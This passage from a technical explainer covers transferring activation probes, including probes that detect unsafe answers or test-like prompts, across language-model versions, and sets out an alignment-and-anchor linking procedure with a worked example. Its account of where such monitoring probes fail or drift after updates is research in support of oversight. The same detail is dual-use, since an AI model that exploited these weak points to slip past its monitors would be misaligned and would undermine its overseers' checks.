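| Which option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99% | 98% |
| Which option is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% | 89% |
| Whether the model's answer is unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85% | 76% |
| Whether its mathematical solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% | 79% |

Some transfers failed completely despite these averages. On the mathematics task, the selected probe had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the pool. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's own angles reached 0.787, so the angles contained the information, but in a form the transferred probe couldn't use. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test to send each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, and Bakker and Louizos suggest this may have contributed. Success on one property gives little assurance of success on another, since probes for the correct answer to trivia questions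 transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.944.

They also tried the method on model updates, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and ordinary answers. Ordinary frozen probes for unsafe requests lost 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC, while probes on angles from six layers joined together lost 0.001 to 0.042. Probes on angles from a single layer were less reliable, and on the larger model they generally lost more than the ordinary probes. Much of the improvement may therefore come from combining layers, and an ordinary probe that reads all six layers would be a fairer comparison.

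According to the geometric argument, recomputing the reference activations after each update should help, because a rotation then moves both sides of every angle. In the main test of updates, Bakker and Louizos kept the original model's reference activations. Recomputing them usually helped the single-layer probes. For the six-layer probes, it made little difference after some updates and increased the loss after others, from 0.036 to 0.065 in one case. Cancelling rotations is therefore not the main reason the six-layer probes were robust.

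None of these results establishes a common scale. The transferred probe keeps its original zero and unit, but an update that adds the same vector to every activation can shrink all the angles and shift every score. Bakker and Louizos also report the share of positive examples detected at a 10% false-alarm rate, which fell from 82.0% to 63.5% for unsafe answers on one dataset. They set the threshold separately for each model to give that rate, so this figure measures ranking among the high scores and does not test whether one model's threshold works for another.

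Angles also capture a real change only relative to the reference examples. If a new version represents both those examples and the prompts under study as more test-like, part of the change may cancel out.

### Alignment first, linking second

Alignment can restore the order of the prompts, and anchor prompts can fix the zero and the unit. A researcher could combine the two as follows:

1. Choose separate sets of alignment prompts, anchor prompts and target prompts.
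2. Run the alignment prompts through both versions and fit the map.
3. Apply the map and the frozen probe to the anchors and targets in the new version.
4. Find the linear conversion that gives the anchors the same mean and standard deviation as in the old version.
5. Apply this conversion to the targets.

Suppose the anchors had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the old version, and the targets averaged 1.0. After mapping, the targets in the new version still average 1.0, so nothing appears to have changed. But the anchors now have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The conversion is

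*x* = 0.2 + (1.0/0.9)(*y* + 0.2)

and it turns the targets' 1.0 into 1.53. The map had subtracted a rise that the alignment prompts shared with the targets but the anchors did not, and the anchors restored it. The conversion also corrects the shrinkage caused by regression. This works only if the anchors kept their true levels, as with any anchor-based link.

If the map removes a difference between kinds of target prompt, such as the 1.6 between coding and chat, anchors can't restore it. To protect the difference, the researcher could leave coding tasks out of the alignment set. But if the remaining prompts have too little in common with coding tasks, the map may not work on them, as with the movie reviews. The researcher could instead use a less flexible map. Lee and Kondor tried Procrustes alignment, which essentially allows only a rotation and so is less able to remove changes specific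 to particular kinds of prompt. It averaged 0.744 between Qwen-7B and Qwen-3B, compared with 0.864 for ridge regression. The drop may be smaller between two versions of the same model, whose activations are usually more alike.

Alignment can remove real changes, so it's worth using only when an update has damaged the ranking. If the old and new scores of a frozen probe still correlate closely within each class, linking through anchors is enough.

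The combined procedure needs alignment texts as well as the 200 or so anchors used for linking. Lee and Kondor recommend at least 10,000 alignment texts for transfer between models, though two close versions might need fewer. The developer must be able to read the new version's activations on these texts. For a single linear probe, the old version's scores are enough and its activations aren't needed, because least squares can predict those scores directly from the new activations. Labels are needed only to check that the mapped probe still separates the classes.

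The deliberately altered copies proposed earlier for testing anchors would also test whether the procedure keeps a real change, which a good AUROC on that check would not show. If their small, medium and large increases in the construct all come out near zero after alignment and linking, the map has removed them, and the researchers need a less flexible map or different alignment prompts.
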